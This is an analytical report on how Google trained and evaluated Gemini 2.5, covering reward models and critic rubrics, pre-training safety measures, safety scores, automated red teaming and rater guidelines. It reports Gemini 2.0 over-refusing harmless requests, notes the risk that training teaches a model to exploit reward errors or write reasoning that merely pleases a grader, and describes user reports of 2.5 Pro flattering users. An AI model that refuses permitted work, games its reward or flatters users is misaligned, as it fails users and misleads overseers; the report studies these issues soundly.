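The March model's reported gain in following instructions fell from 12.6 points to 4.3, although the model had not changed. Google had revised its tests, including the automated grader, and it warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. If the revised tests are more accurate, as Google says, the April card overstated this gain about threefold and understated the improvement in text safety by about half. Revising the tests moved the instruction-following score by 8.3 points, more than the 6.6 points from replacing the March model with the May one. A small difference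 between two cards is therefore poor evidence that the training changed.

The dispute continued after the full technical report came out in June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

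Much of the disagreement over timing is about whether a preview counts as a release. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. That definition makes more sense for a safety report, because a preview exposes people to the same model, and Google was already offering this one widely to American college students.

In April, the critics had the stronger argument about the card's content. The White House commitments called for the results of adversarial testing and dangerous-capability evaluations, and the first card had neither. The commitments allowed companies to withhold capability results that would be irresponsible to publish, but Google published its results three weeks later, so this exception hardly explains why the first card omitted them.

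A complete model card, published on time, could have met these commitments without explaining how Google trained the model. The passages that the critics quoted cover capabilities, limitations, risks and test results, and do not require a company to describe its post-training data, reward model or instructions to raters.

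## Gemini 2.5 on reward models and reinforcement learning

Google's model cards had listed "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" without explaining it. The Gemini 2.5 technical report of June 2025 explains it in the chapter on safety. The report also has short passages on post-training in general and on training the model to think before it answers, but both mostly name techniques and give few details.

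### More reinforcement learning and new kinds of reward

The Gemini 2.5 report's general discussion of post-training is two paragraphs long. In it, Google says it focused on data quality in SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and used the model itself to help with quality control. Those paragraphs don't explain what the model did, but other parts of the report give some idea. Google generates training prompts from conversations between models, has a model grade responses during training, and uses model-based checks to find benchmark questions that have leaked into the training data.

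Google also gave reinforcement learning more compute than before, and says that changes to the algorithm made long runs more stable. It names neither the algorithm nor the amount of compute, so the increase could be small or large. "Stable" may mean only that training didn't break down numerically, or it may mean that the answers kept improving for longer before the model began to exploit errors in its reward.

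Google also changed the rewards, and says it focused on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the response. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they are harder to exploit than a neural reward model, which makes large amounts of reinforcement learning practical. For tasks a program can't check, such as writing a good condolence letter, a generative reward comes from a language model that reads the response and produces a judgement.

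Google now offers both kinds of reward to customers who want to tune a Gemini model. In Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, a guide to tuning the later Gemini 3.5 Flash, the customer can supply a function that scores each answer or have a language model score it. The guide doesn't show how Google trained Gemini 2.5. For that model, Google names the two kinds of reward but doesn't specify which tasks used which, or in what proportion.

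Google is equally brief about the "environments" in which Gemini 2.5 learned to take several steps and use tools. In such an environment, a model might open a file, change some code, run the tests and try again if they fail. If the reward arrives only at the end, the training algorithm has to determine which earlier steps contributed to it. Google mentions a "diverse set of engineering tasks" for coding, and says the model learned to search, reason about the results and search again. It doesn't describe any particular environment or how it scored the model's work.

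The benchmark results are consistent with verifiable rewards having mattered. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with answers that a program can check, 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% and 2.5 Pro scored 88.0%. Scores on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, rose less, from 24.9% to 54.0%. But Gemini 2.5 also generates reasoning before it answers, which helps with mathematics regardless of where the reward comes from.

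### Thinking before answering

Earlier Gemini models answered immediately. Google used reinforcement learning to train the thinking models to do more computation first, which can involve tens of thousands of passes through the network. Google released an experimental version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024 and then built thinking into the 2.5 models for every kind of task. The model decides how long to think, but users can set a limit.

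In its July 2025 revision of the report, Google added an experiment in which it varied the thinking budget from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy rose with the budget on tests of mathematics, coding and science. This is good evidence that the finished model uses extra thinking time, but readers can learn little from it about the training, because Google doesn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

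Google also doesn't say whether it rewarded only the final answer or the reasoning as well. If it rewarded the reasoning, the model might have learned to write thoughts that look acceptable to a grader, and those thoughts would be a worse guide to why it answered or refused.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August, is slightly more specific about data. It covers a version that explores several hypotheses in parallel. Google trained this version with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use more data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, but the card does not explain these techniques. Google also gave the version access to a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems.

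### How RL*F produces a reward

Google describes the structure of reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback (RL*F). The reward combines a signal from the Data Reward Model (DRM), which Google trains on human preferences, with a signal from the Critic, a model prompted to grade responses against a written rubric.

Google collects prompts from conversations between people and models, or between two models, and tries to cover its safety policies and the ways people use Gemini. To train the DRM, it then generates a "representative sample" of the model's responses to each prompt. The sample needs to be representative because a reward model is most reliable on the kinds of response it was trained on. If every sampled response were a polite refusal or a perfect answer, the DRM would learn little about mediocre responses.

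People then give feedback on the responses, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Google says the DRM "amortizes" this preference data, meaning that the same human judgements can be used many times. Google doesn't specify the loss it used. It also doesn't say whether the DRM has the separate helpfulness, factuality and safety heads that Google described in December 2023.

The Critic's language ability is already good enough for it to apply a rubric, so Google can give it one and have it start grading without training it on new preference data.

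An example helps here. The order of the steps comes from Google, but the prompts, responses, rubric and scores are invented.

1. A tester asks Gemini how to open a filing cabinet after losing the key.
2. Google samples three responses. One refuses to help anyone break into property, another suggests ordering a replacement key with the number on the lock, and another explains how to drill out the lock.
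3. Raters prefer the drilling instructions, then the replacement key, then the refusal. Google trains the DRM on these preferences and many others.
4. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a question about a locked toolbox. It writes two new responses, one about drilling and one about a replacement key. No rater has seen either.
5. The DRM gives the drilling answer 0.95 and the replacement-key answer 0.60, because raters liked similar drilling instructions better.
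6. The Critic grades the same responses on whether they solve the user's problem and whether they would help a thief. It gives the drilling answer 0.50 and the replacement-key answer 0.80.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response, so how Google combines the two scores affects what behaviour the model learns. If Google averages them, the drilling answer wins by 0.725 to 0.70. If Google uses the lower score, so that a response has to score well on both the DRM and the Critic, the replacement-key answer wins by 0.60 to 0.50.

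Google has not published the rubrics or the rule for combining the signals. It also doesn't explain how RL*F relates to the rewards in its general account of post-training. The Critic looks like an example of a "model-based generative reward", but Google doesn't describe it as one or say whether a single training run mixes RL*F with verifiable rewards.

Later versions of the report don't fill these gaps. The current description of RL*F is the same as the one Google published in June 2025, including the phrase "For both DRM training", which seems to be missing a second item. Google has only corrected the grammar in the rest of the passage on safety training.

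### What changes when a rubric replaces preference labels

Suppose Google finds that Gemini refuses too many questions about locks. If the reward came only from the DRM, Google would have to collect new comparisons and retrain the DRM before it could repeat the reinforcement learning. With a Critic, it can rewrite a line of the rubric and regrade a stored set of responses to see whether the change works. This is presumably what Google means by saying that work on the rubric can happen "offline". Google still has to repeat the reinforcement learning, but it can start much sooner.

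Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* also uses a model to apply written principles, but the model's choices between responses become training data for a reward model. Google's Critic grades responses directly, so a new rubric can affect the reward without retraining any model except Gemini.

The rubric also relies on its writers' judgement rather than the raters'. Raters may prefer a response because it is clearer, warmer or simply longer, and the DRM learns from those preferences even if nobody at Google intended to reward them. Rubric writers can state exactly what they want, but they may forget something that any rater would notice. This is a good reason to use both signals, although Google doesn't give its own reason.

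A rubric grade can also have a fixed meaning, such as "this response violates the policy". The standard reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so a DRM trained with it can predict which response raters would prefer but not whether either is acceptable.

Google points out that critics "do not require additional data". They can produce grades without it, but Google would need human judgements to check whether the Critic applies a rubric as people would, and it reports no such comparison. The Critic may also share the trained model's mistakes. Kavukcuoglu had said that Google used Gemini to critique responses for the 2.0 models. If the 2.5 Critic is also a Gemini model, and it and the trained model both treat a dangerous combination of medicines as safe, the Critic could give full marks to an answer that recommends it.

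In *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, Mowshowitz worries that RL*F will run into Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. He slightly misreads the method, saying that the Critic compares responses, whereas Google describes people comparing them. His worry still applies, because a model under strong training pressure can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric while giving the user a worse answer.

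Having two signals should help, because a response that exploits a flaw in the Critic may still score badly with the DRM. Google also runs evaluations throughout RL*F to watch for problems. But it typically bases the automated evaluations that guide development on the same policies and statements of desired behaviour it trains the model to follow. If those statements omit something important, the rubric and the evaluations could both miss it.

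Google comes closest to explaining who writes instructions for a judging model when it describes automated red teaming, in which Gemini models try to provoke bad responses from Gemini and other models score the results. Policy experts write some of the guidelines for these judges, and Gemini writes others, which people review before use. The Critic's rubrics may come from a similar process, but Google doesn't say so.

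### Supervised fine-tuning for safety

Before RL*F, Google uses SFT to correct specific failures. It looks for them with existing models and tools, or by having people talk to Gemini, and tries to cover all its safety policies across common uses of the model.

For Gemini 1.0, Google described using this process to correct harmful responses. In the 2.5 report, Google says it also uses the process if the model "refuses when a helpful, non-policy-violating answer exists". This change is important because corrected refusals teach the model when caution is unnecessary.

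Google again leaves out the proportions, so the corrected refusals may have been too few to make much difference.

Google writes the corrected responses using its own data generation recipes, again "loosely inspired" by *Constitutional AI*, and revisions by people. It then tests the new model, finds more failures and repeats the process. Automated red teaming speeds this up. Its attacking models earn a reward for provoking responses that break a policy or are unhelpful. Google says it can generate thousands of informative examples per hour for each area it tests. It feeds the failures back into its evaluations and training data.

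### Safety measures in pre-training

Google lists several safety measures that come before post-training but affect what post-training can achieve.

Google's simplest measure is to filter out pre-training text that falls under its "strictest policies", which it doesn't identify. The other policies may therefore have no corresponding filter, which would leave later training to teach the model how to handle the material they cover.

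Google also says it uses conditional pre-training. It promises to explain its approaches, but it includes entries only for filtering, SFT and RL*F. The Deep Think card also lists conditional pre-training without describing it.

Other researchers have published methods of this kind. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used a reward model to score the training text, then taught a language model to predict the text together with information about its score. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), they put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model still learns from the bad text, but associates that text with the bad marker. When someone later puts the good marker before a request, the model writes the kind of text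 that followed that marker in training.

Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using preferences in pre-training, testing each on three tasks. Conditional training gave one of the best trade-offs between following preferences and keeping the model capable. Using preferences from the start worked much better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which has to remove unwanted behavior the model has already learned.

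*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a related method that inserts a warning marker throughout unsafe passages. When the model generates text, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the marker.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why such labels give a developer more control. Suppose a model has learned from both Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, it has to infer from the conversation which kind of text comes next, so a user can push it towards Reddit by writing like a Reddit user. A model that receives the source as a separate input doesn't have to infer it. The researchers built a 3-billion-parameter model that takes hundreds of such labels through a channel that the text can't alter. It was easier to steer than comparable open models and much more resistant to prompts designed to counteract the steering.

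Google may use simple markers, something more elaborate, or a different method under the same name. If it does label unsafe text, Gemini's caution could come partly from pre-training, which an outsider who looked only at post-training would miss.

The last measure is a test Google has run during pre-training since Gemini 2.0. It evaluates how well the model "can be steered towards different viewpoints and values", which Google says helps with alignment in post-training. Google doesn't publish the questions, the viewpoints or any results.

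Such a test would probably be useful because, under the textbook RLHF objective, training scales up the probability that a response already has. Multiplying the odds by 22,000 raises a one-in-a-million response to about 2%, but a one-in-a-billion response to only about 0.002%. If pre-training has left the model almost unable to express a viewpoint, that viewpoint will be hard to restore through reinforcement learning, so Google would do better to find out early. The test might also show whether conditional pre-training is working, though Google doesn't link the two.

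### The LMArena gains

The headline evidence for Google's post-training work is its models' scores on LMArena. Google reports that 2.5 Pro gained 122 points over 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash gained 111 over 1.5 Flash. LMArena uses the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 122 points means voters would be expected to prefer 2.5 Pro to the older model about 67% of the time, leaving ties aside. The figure for Flash is about 65%, and both are large improvements.

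Google credits the gains to better data, more compute, improved algorithms and expanded capabilities in its passage on post-training, but it also reports "a considerable boost in performance straight out of pre-training" in the passage on architecture. The 2.5 models also have newer knowledge than the 1.5 models and think before answering. Flash was distilled from a larger model, so part of its gain may come from a better teacher. Google published no comparison that changed only one of these things, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 122 points came from reinforcement learning, let alone from the Critic.

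In June 2025, Google announced that an updated preview of 2.5 Pro scored 24 points higher than the May version. Google is very unlikely to have pre-trained a new model in that time, so changes in post-training probably account for most of the gain. The 122 points probably include these 24, because Google took its scores from the site on 16 June, after the update.

Even this doesn't show that the model became more useful. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the update had also improved the style and structure of responses, and voters may reward style as well as substance. Mowshowitz thinks Google was optimising for benchmarks and "benchmark-like things" in post-training, though he doesn't accuse it of cheating. In his experience, some of the behaviours that win Gemini votes make it worse to use.

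## Gemini 2.5 on refusals, helpfulness and tone

Google didn't spell out its desiderata in the first model cards for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, but it lists them next to its content policies in the June 2025 technical report. In that report, it also admits that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests and gives scores for how far the 2.5 models corrected this.

### The policies and the desiderata

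The content policies cover six kinds of material that Gemini should not produce:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech, such as dehumanising members of protected groups
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus.

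The policies apply whether the user supplies text, images, audio or video.

The only two desiderata are to help the user and to assume good intent. Gemini should refuse only if "it is not possible to find a response" that meets the user's goals without breaking a policy. When it has to refuse, it should do so respectfully and without guessing at the user's motives.

Taken literally, the rule on helping is demanding. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a character builds a bomb, the most obvious answer might include working instructions, which the dangerous-content policy prohibits. But a tense scene without the instructions would serve the novelist just as well, so Gemini should write that scene rather than refuse.

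The policies still take priority, so the right number of refusals depends on how broadly Google reads them. "Activities that could cause real-world harm" might cover only acts like bomb-making, or also drilling out a lock or fasting for three days. Google presumably settles such cases in the guidelines for its judging models, but it hasn't published them.

Elsewhere in the report, Google says that Gemini should offer multiple perspectives where no consensus exists. It doesn't list this among its desiderata, and none of its published scores clearly measures it.

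### How the rules become scores

Google builds metrics from the policies and desiderata and typically turns them into automated evaluations that it runs on successive versions of the model. In such an evaluation, the model usually responds to a set of prompts, an automatic grader marks each response, and the score is the share that pass or fail.

Google publishes neither the prompts nor the grader's instructions. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) roughly describes what each score covers. Three scores count violations of the content policies, one each for text, multiple languages, and responses to images. Another measures how well the model follows instructions while remaining safe, which Google labels "helpfulness / instruction following" in the technical report.

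Tone is the most vaguely defined of the three. In the technical report, Google says it tracks how "objective or respectful" the model's tone is, and it promises less "lecturing" of users. The Flash model card describes the test in one place as measuring the tone of refusals and in another as measuring tone on sensitive topics. The difference matters because a test of refusals alone would miss a response that answers a question about alcohol and then lectures the user about drinking.

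A test of refusals alone could also give a misleading tone score. When a model stops refusing harmless questions, the grader sees a different set of refusals, so the score can change even if the model words the remaining refusals as before.

### The changes since Gemini 1.5

Google compares 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro 002, and compares the three smaller models with 1.5 Flash 002. Lower scores are better for violations, and higher scores are better for the other two tests.

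| Automated test | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −14.3% | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, other languages | −7.3% | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, images | +4.6% | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness | −19.7% | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |
| Tone | +8.4% | +1.5% | +7.9% | +18.4% |

Google says the 2.0 models were "substantially safer" than the 1.5 models but over-refused "on a wide variety of benign user requests". The scores fit this description, since both 2.0 models broke the text policies much less often but scored much lower on helpfulness.

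For Gemini 2.5, Google focused on reducing these refusals. Helpfulness scores rose above those of the 1.5 models, and 2.5 Flash scored 26.8 points higher than 2.0 Flash. The 2.0 models had over-refused even though Google had already used critic feedback for them. Google may have changed the critic's rubric, the training examples or something else for 2.5, but it doesn't say which change helped.

All four models broke the policies more often than their predecessors when the prompt included an image. Google reports finding no egregious losses in any of these cases, or in the increase for 2.5 Flash in other languages.

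### Why the percentages are hard to interpret

The table doesn't include starting rates. Google also doesn't say in the report whether the figures are percentage points or proportional changes, though in its model cards it calls such figures absolute changes, meaning percentage points.

If the table works the same way, 1.5 Flash must have broken a policy on at least 14.3% of the English text prompts, because Flash-Lite's violation rate was 14.3 points lower and no rate can be negative. The rate for 2.5 Flash must then have been at least 6.1%. The test probably consists largely of prompts meant to cause trouble, so these rates are less alarming than they would be for everyday use. The same reasoning places 1.5 Flash's helpfulness score between 19.7% and 86.4%, a range too wide to be useful.

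In the May model card, 2.5 Pro's text violations were 8.6 points below 1.5 Pro's. In June the difference was 0.9 points. Google had updated the model and revised its text safety tests again in between, so the safety gain may have nearly disappeared or may never have been that large.

The automatic grader also makes mistakes. Google's staff reviewed flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives (acceptable responses the grader had flagged) or "not egregious". Most came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, usually for creative work such as historical fiction.

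False positives unfairly raise the measured violation rate of a model that answers more prompts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers but never flags a refusal. An old model answers 500 of 1,000 borderline prompts, all acceptably, and the grader flags 50 of them. A new model answers 800, again all acceptably, and the grader flags 80. The measured violation rate rises from 5% to 8%, although neither model has broken a policy.

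But Google groups these errors with real violations that it considered mild. It doesn't report how many of each there were or what would count as egregious. Gemini 2.5 was about as safe as its predecessors' scores would suggest if nearly all were false positives, but if nearly all were mild violations, Google had accepted more of them in exchange for fewer refusals. Reviewing flagged responses also can't find violations the grader missed.

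The assurance evaluations are better evidence in one respect, because the development team doesn't see the prompts. Google found in these evaluations that the 2.5 models broke the content policies less often than the 1.5 and 2.0 models in most modalities. Images again had a relatively high violation rate, and the rates for all prompts tended to be slightly higher when the model's thinking was visible. Google gives no numbers for these results.

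Google wants Gemini to decline when a user asks for a conclusion about a person that a photo can't support. In the assurance tests, the 2.0 and 2.5 models drew fewer such conclusions than the 1.5 models, but they were more likely to draw them about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin, a disparity that average refusal rates would hide.

### The reports about Gemini 2.5 Flash

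The press reported the safety scores in spring 2025, after Google had released a preview of 2.5 Flash. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reported increases of 4.1% in unsafe text and 9.6% in unsafe image captions over the previous model. It also reported that Google planned to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls.

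The figures are correct, but they are percentage points, so the proportional increase was larger.

In the Flash card, Google explains the preview's increase in text violations by saying that newer models are more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. It adds that the manual review found little cause for concern. The preview had also gained 30.1 points on following instructions. When Google updated the card on 26 June for the final version of the model, the increase in text violations had roughly doubled, to 8.7 points.

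The technical report, published nine days earlier, compares 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with the same 1.5 model, so subtracting one column from the other should give roughly the same changes as those in the card. The last column below shows the result.

| Change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, in points | Preview, card | Final model, card | Implied by the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 | +4.5 |
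| Policy violations, multiple languages | −0.5 | +1.6 | +8.9 |
| Policy violations, images | +9.6 | +12.9 | +1.2 |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 | +6.4 |
| Following instructions | +30.1 | +33.5 | +26.8 |

The report and the card both show that 2.5 Flash was much more helpful than 2.0 Flash and broke the policies somewhat more often, but they differ widely on the size of the increase in violations. For images, it is about ten times as large in the card as in the report. Google says it computed the card's scores with improved evaluations, which may explain the gap, but readers have no good way to tell which document better measures how much safety Google gave up.

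Google's assurance evaluations found "similar safety performance" for the two Flash models. The 2.5 Flash card lists only tone as a main safety limitation, whereas the cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro also listed over-refusal. Google apparently thought it had largely fixed over-refusal in 2.5 Flash.

### Automated red teaming

A model can do well on a familiar set of prompts and still fail on new ones, so Google also reports results from automated red teaming. Gemini models act as attackers and may start from a policy guideline, a trending topic or a past incident. They send prompts in ordinary language to the Gemini model being tested, and see its responses but not its parameters. Other Gemini models, some of them fine-tuned for the job, score each exchange, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts.

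Google published these results:

| Model | Dangerous-content violations | Helpfulness violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash 002 | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 Pro 002 | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| 2.0 Flash | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 6.1% |

Mowshowitz, who had also criticised RL*F, thought the models did remarkably poorly on Google's own measures, both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The failure rates are high, but ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because the attackers search for weak points and get better at finding them. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves. Both kinds of failure became less common between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5, as one would hope if the models had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

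Google reports red-teaming results for only one of its six policies, dangerous content, but its manual review had found the new losses mainly in sexual and hateful material. The red-teaming results therefore can't show how much worse the model became in those areas.

The helpfulness column also seems inconsistent with Google's other findings. Google says that 2.0 Flash over-refused, and the model scored 13.2 points lower than 1.5 Flash on the automated helpfulness test. Yet it had fewer helpfulness violations than 1.5 Flash in red teaming, and Google cites the "consistent reduction" in these violations as a success. The judges may have counted many kinds of unhelpful answer, so that improvements elsewhere outweighed the extra refusals, or the attackers may have rarely asked the kinds of harmless question that 2.0 Flash refused. Either way, red teaming seems to have missed the over-refusal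 that Google was trying to correct, so the further fall in violations to 6.6% for 2.5 Flash is weak evidence that Google corrected it.

### Did Google remove the trade-off or move it?

A developer can reduce refusals by making a model more willing to answer requests in general, but then it will also answer more harmful ones. If the model instead gets better at judging which requests are harmful, over-refusals and violations can both fall.

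On English text, Gemini 2.5 improved on Gemini 1.5 in both helpfulness and safety, so Google did more than shift the balance between them. For 2.5 Pro, helpfulness rose by 14.8 points with no increase in text violations. The change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash looks more like a shift, because text violations rose by about 4 to 9 points, depending on the document. That shift was still worthwhile if most of the extra violations were mild or false positives. It is harder to defend for images, where violations increased between Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 and again between 2.0 and 2.5 Flash.

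Outside tests support Google's admission about the 2.0 models. In *aiXamine* (2025), a safety evaluation of many models, 2.0 Flash scored well on three tests of over-refusal, between 89 and 97 out of 100. But it scored only 64.5 on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, compared with 92.6 for GPT-4o and 73.7 for the small Llama 3.1-8B.

Results from Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash was not simply too cautious. The researchers instructed models to persuade a user of a harmful view, on topics such as violence and human trafficking, and counted how often the models tried. Gemini 2.0 Flash tried nearly 100% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more helpful on Google's tests, tried 35% of the time.

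2.0 Flash refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous and complied with dangerous requests of a kind it may not have learned to recognise. A single scale from cautious to willing can't describe this behaviour. The model's training had probably tied refusal too closely to particular topics and wordings. If so, better examples could reduce both kinds of error.

Kowal and colleagues found that the improvement in 2.5 Pro wasn't stable. The compliance rate varied greatly between releases, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. For Gemini 3, the rate was about 90% on the low reasoning setting and about 25% on high. Google's tests may not have covered persuasion, and developers can easily change a behaviour by accident if they don't measure it.

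In other tests from 2025, Gemini 2.5 was more willing to comply than its main competitors. Nous Research, which develops deliberately permissive models, wrote 166 prompts of the kinds that leading models usually refuse. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals. In the company's *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), 2.5 Pro scored 24.2 and 2.5 Flash 19.1, compared with 17.7 for GPT-4o, 17.0 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and 11.3 for GPT-5. Many of the refusals may have been justified, since other developers' models usually refuse these requests too, so the test can't establish whether Gemini over-refuses.

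Refusals were also becoming less common in other developers' models. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, compared models including 2.5 Flash and found that refusals to write controversial content had declined since 2024. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that also tracks these refusals, ranked Google seventh of 19 developers for willingness to write such content. Part of Google's change may therefore reflect a general shift in what developers thought acceptable.

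More recent studies show that a single refusal rate can hide large differences between requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models, including Google's, on requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biology questions, changing how the prompts were framed raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

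A refusal may come from the provider's filters rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the two separately. Over 7,664 prompts, filters stopped Anthropic's Opus 5 from answering 794 times, slightly more often than the model itself refused. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, input filters blocked a response only 38 and 19 times. Refusal rates for these later Gemini models are therefore a fairly good guide to the behaviour that training produced, at least for developers who use them directly.

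The best way to measure the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness is to pair harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does this and averages the two results, with more weight on refusals. The average prevents a model that refuses everything from coming first, but readers still need both results to see whether a new model is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or only refuses more often.

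Google has since moved somewhat towards reporting violations and unjustified refusals separately. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports 3.1 points fewer text violations than 2.5 Flash "while keeping unjustified refusals low". The card for a later model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, has a row for unjustified refusals, which shows a change of +0.8 points. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, because Google calls the change "non-egregious", a label it normally attaches to losses, but describes the test as measuring an ability, which would make an increase a gain.

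The trade-off also appears in a later model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. It reports better safety and tone than the previous Flash-Lite model but slightly worse results on unjustified refusals, which the company attributes to the model having become more likely to refuse.

### Tone as a target

The 18.4-point gain in tone is the largest improvement in the 2.5 Pro column. Google has also extended automated red teaming to look for failures of tone, helpfulness and neutrality. This extension dismayed Mowshowitz, who expected it to give Gemini a very poor personality. He thinks the people and models that judge personality have bad taste, so training a model to please them makes it flattering and uncreative. He had noticed this in the June 2025 update of 2.5 Pro, and he quotes users who say the model praised every question they asked as excellent or insightful.

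These complaints are anecdotal, and automated tone scores may not have caused the flattery. Training on human preferences could equally have caused it, since raters and LMArena voters may enjoy praise. But the worry about tone scores is still reasonable, because an automated judge that scores responses on respect and assuming good intent would be unlikely to penalize flattery.

Google defines tone in terms of refusals and sensitive topics, so a model could score well even if it opened every ordinary answer with a compliment. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.7 points higher on tone than 2.0 Flash, but Google still warned in the same model card that it could sound "preachy", so a higher score doesn't mean that the problem is gone.

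## What the reports say about human raters, and what is known from elsewhere

If Gemini flatters its users, it may have learned to do so from the people who rated its responses. Google describes several of the tasks it gives raters but doesn't publish the instructions they follow. Most of what outsiders know about those instructions comes from the press.

### What Google says raters do

The fullest account is in the rewritten Gemini 1.0 report. According to Google, a human expert may write an SFT example from scratch, or a person may revise or review one written by a model. For the reward model, raters compare several responses or give feedback on a single one, and the criteria include creativity, safety and factuality. Raters also compare two models without knowing which is which, and Google averages their ratings into a side-by-side score between −1.5 and 1.5.

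Google explains in detail one rating task, which tests how well a model follows complex prompts. Raters see a prompt, the model's response and a list of the prompt's instructions, of which there can be dozens. They decide whether the response follows each one. Gemini Advanced, the version of the chatbot that ran on the largest 1.0 model, did best.

| Model | Individual instructions followed | Responses that followed every instruction |
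|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, post-trained | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemini with Pro | 77.8% | 38.5% |
| Gemini Advanced with Ultra | 87.4% | 54.1% |

The figures in the second column are much lower because one mistake makes the whole response count as a failure, and Google found that mistakes were spread widely across responses. If mistakes were independent, a model that follows each instruction 87.4% of the time would follow all five instructions in a prompt only 51% of the time.

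Raters' mistakes add up in the same way. If raters wrongly marked 3% of followed instructions as failed, even a perfect model would get full marks on only 86% of five-instruction prompts. Google gives margins of error for these results but doesn't report how often two raters agreed.

Raters also check translations. To train Gemini in other languages, Google machine-translated some of its English examples and had at least three people rate each translated prompt and response. It kept the pair if a majority called the translation accurate. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time.

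Annotators check responses by hand for factual errors and judge whether a claim about a person in a photo relies on something visible in it. Experienced content moderators find images for safety tests and write questions meant to provoke a harmful answer. People then judge the model's responses.

The Gemini 2.5 report is briefer about human raters. In its description of safety training, people look for failures by talking to the model, revise SFT responses, compare candidate responses for the Data Reward Model and review content that an automatic grader has flagged. The description doesn't cover who these people are or how Google prepares them.

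### What Google leaves out

The most important omission is the rater guidelines. Google lists broad criteria such as creativity and safety, but its accounts of post-training don't include the instructions raters use to weigh one against another.

Google also doesn't say how many raters it used or where they lived. The 1.0 report does say that 164 Google employees from 65 offices in 24 countries tested Gemini Advanced, and it reports more than 100,000 safety ratings. Google also ran several rounds of "persona evaluations" to check the chatbot's tone, but it doesn't describe the persona it wanted or say who judged the results.

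Google also doesn't report how much raters agreed when they compared responses, though OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Low agreement can mean that the guidelines are vague or that people want different things from a chatbot. Google built automated evaluators that it says "faithfully imitate human preferences", but it doesn't report how often they agree with people.

The majority vote on translations is the only rule Google gives for settling disagreements between raters. It would work less well for tone, because raters can disagree about tone without any of them being wrong, whereas a translation is usually either accurate or not. If two raters find a reply friendly and a third finds it patronising, the third may come from a country where many users would agree with her, but a majority vote would discard her view.

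### How one guideline can set a model's tone

Suppose a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. One response gives the steps. Another gives the same steps but first warns that knives are dangerous and suggests hiring a professional.

The same raters may judge the same responses differently depending on their guidelines. Perhaps four in five will choose a response with a safety warning if the guidelines tell them to prefer responses that point out risks, and perhaps four in five will choose the one without it if the guidelines tell them to mark down warnings the user doesn't need. Raters can therefore choose the response with the warning even if they don't like being warned.

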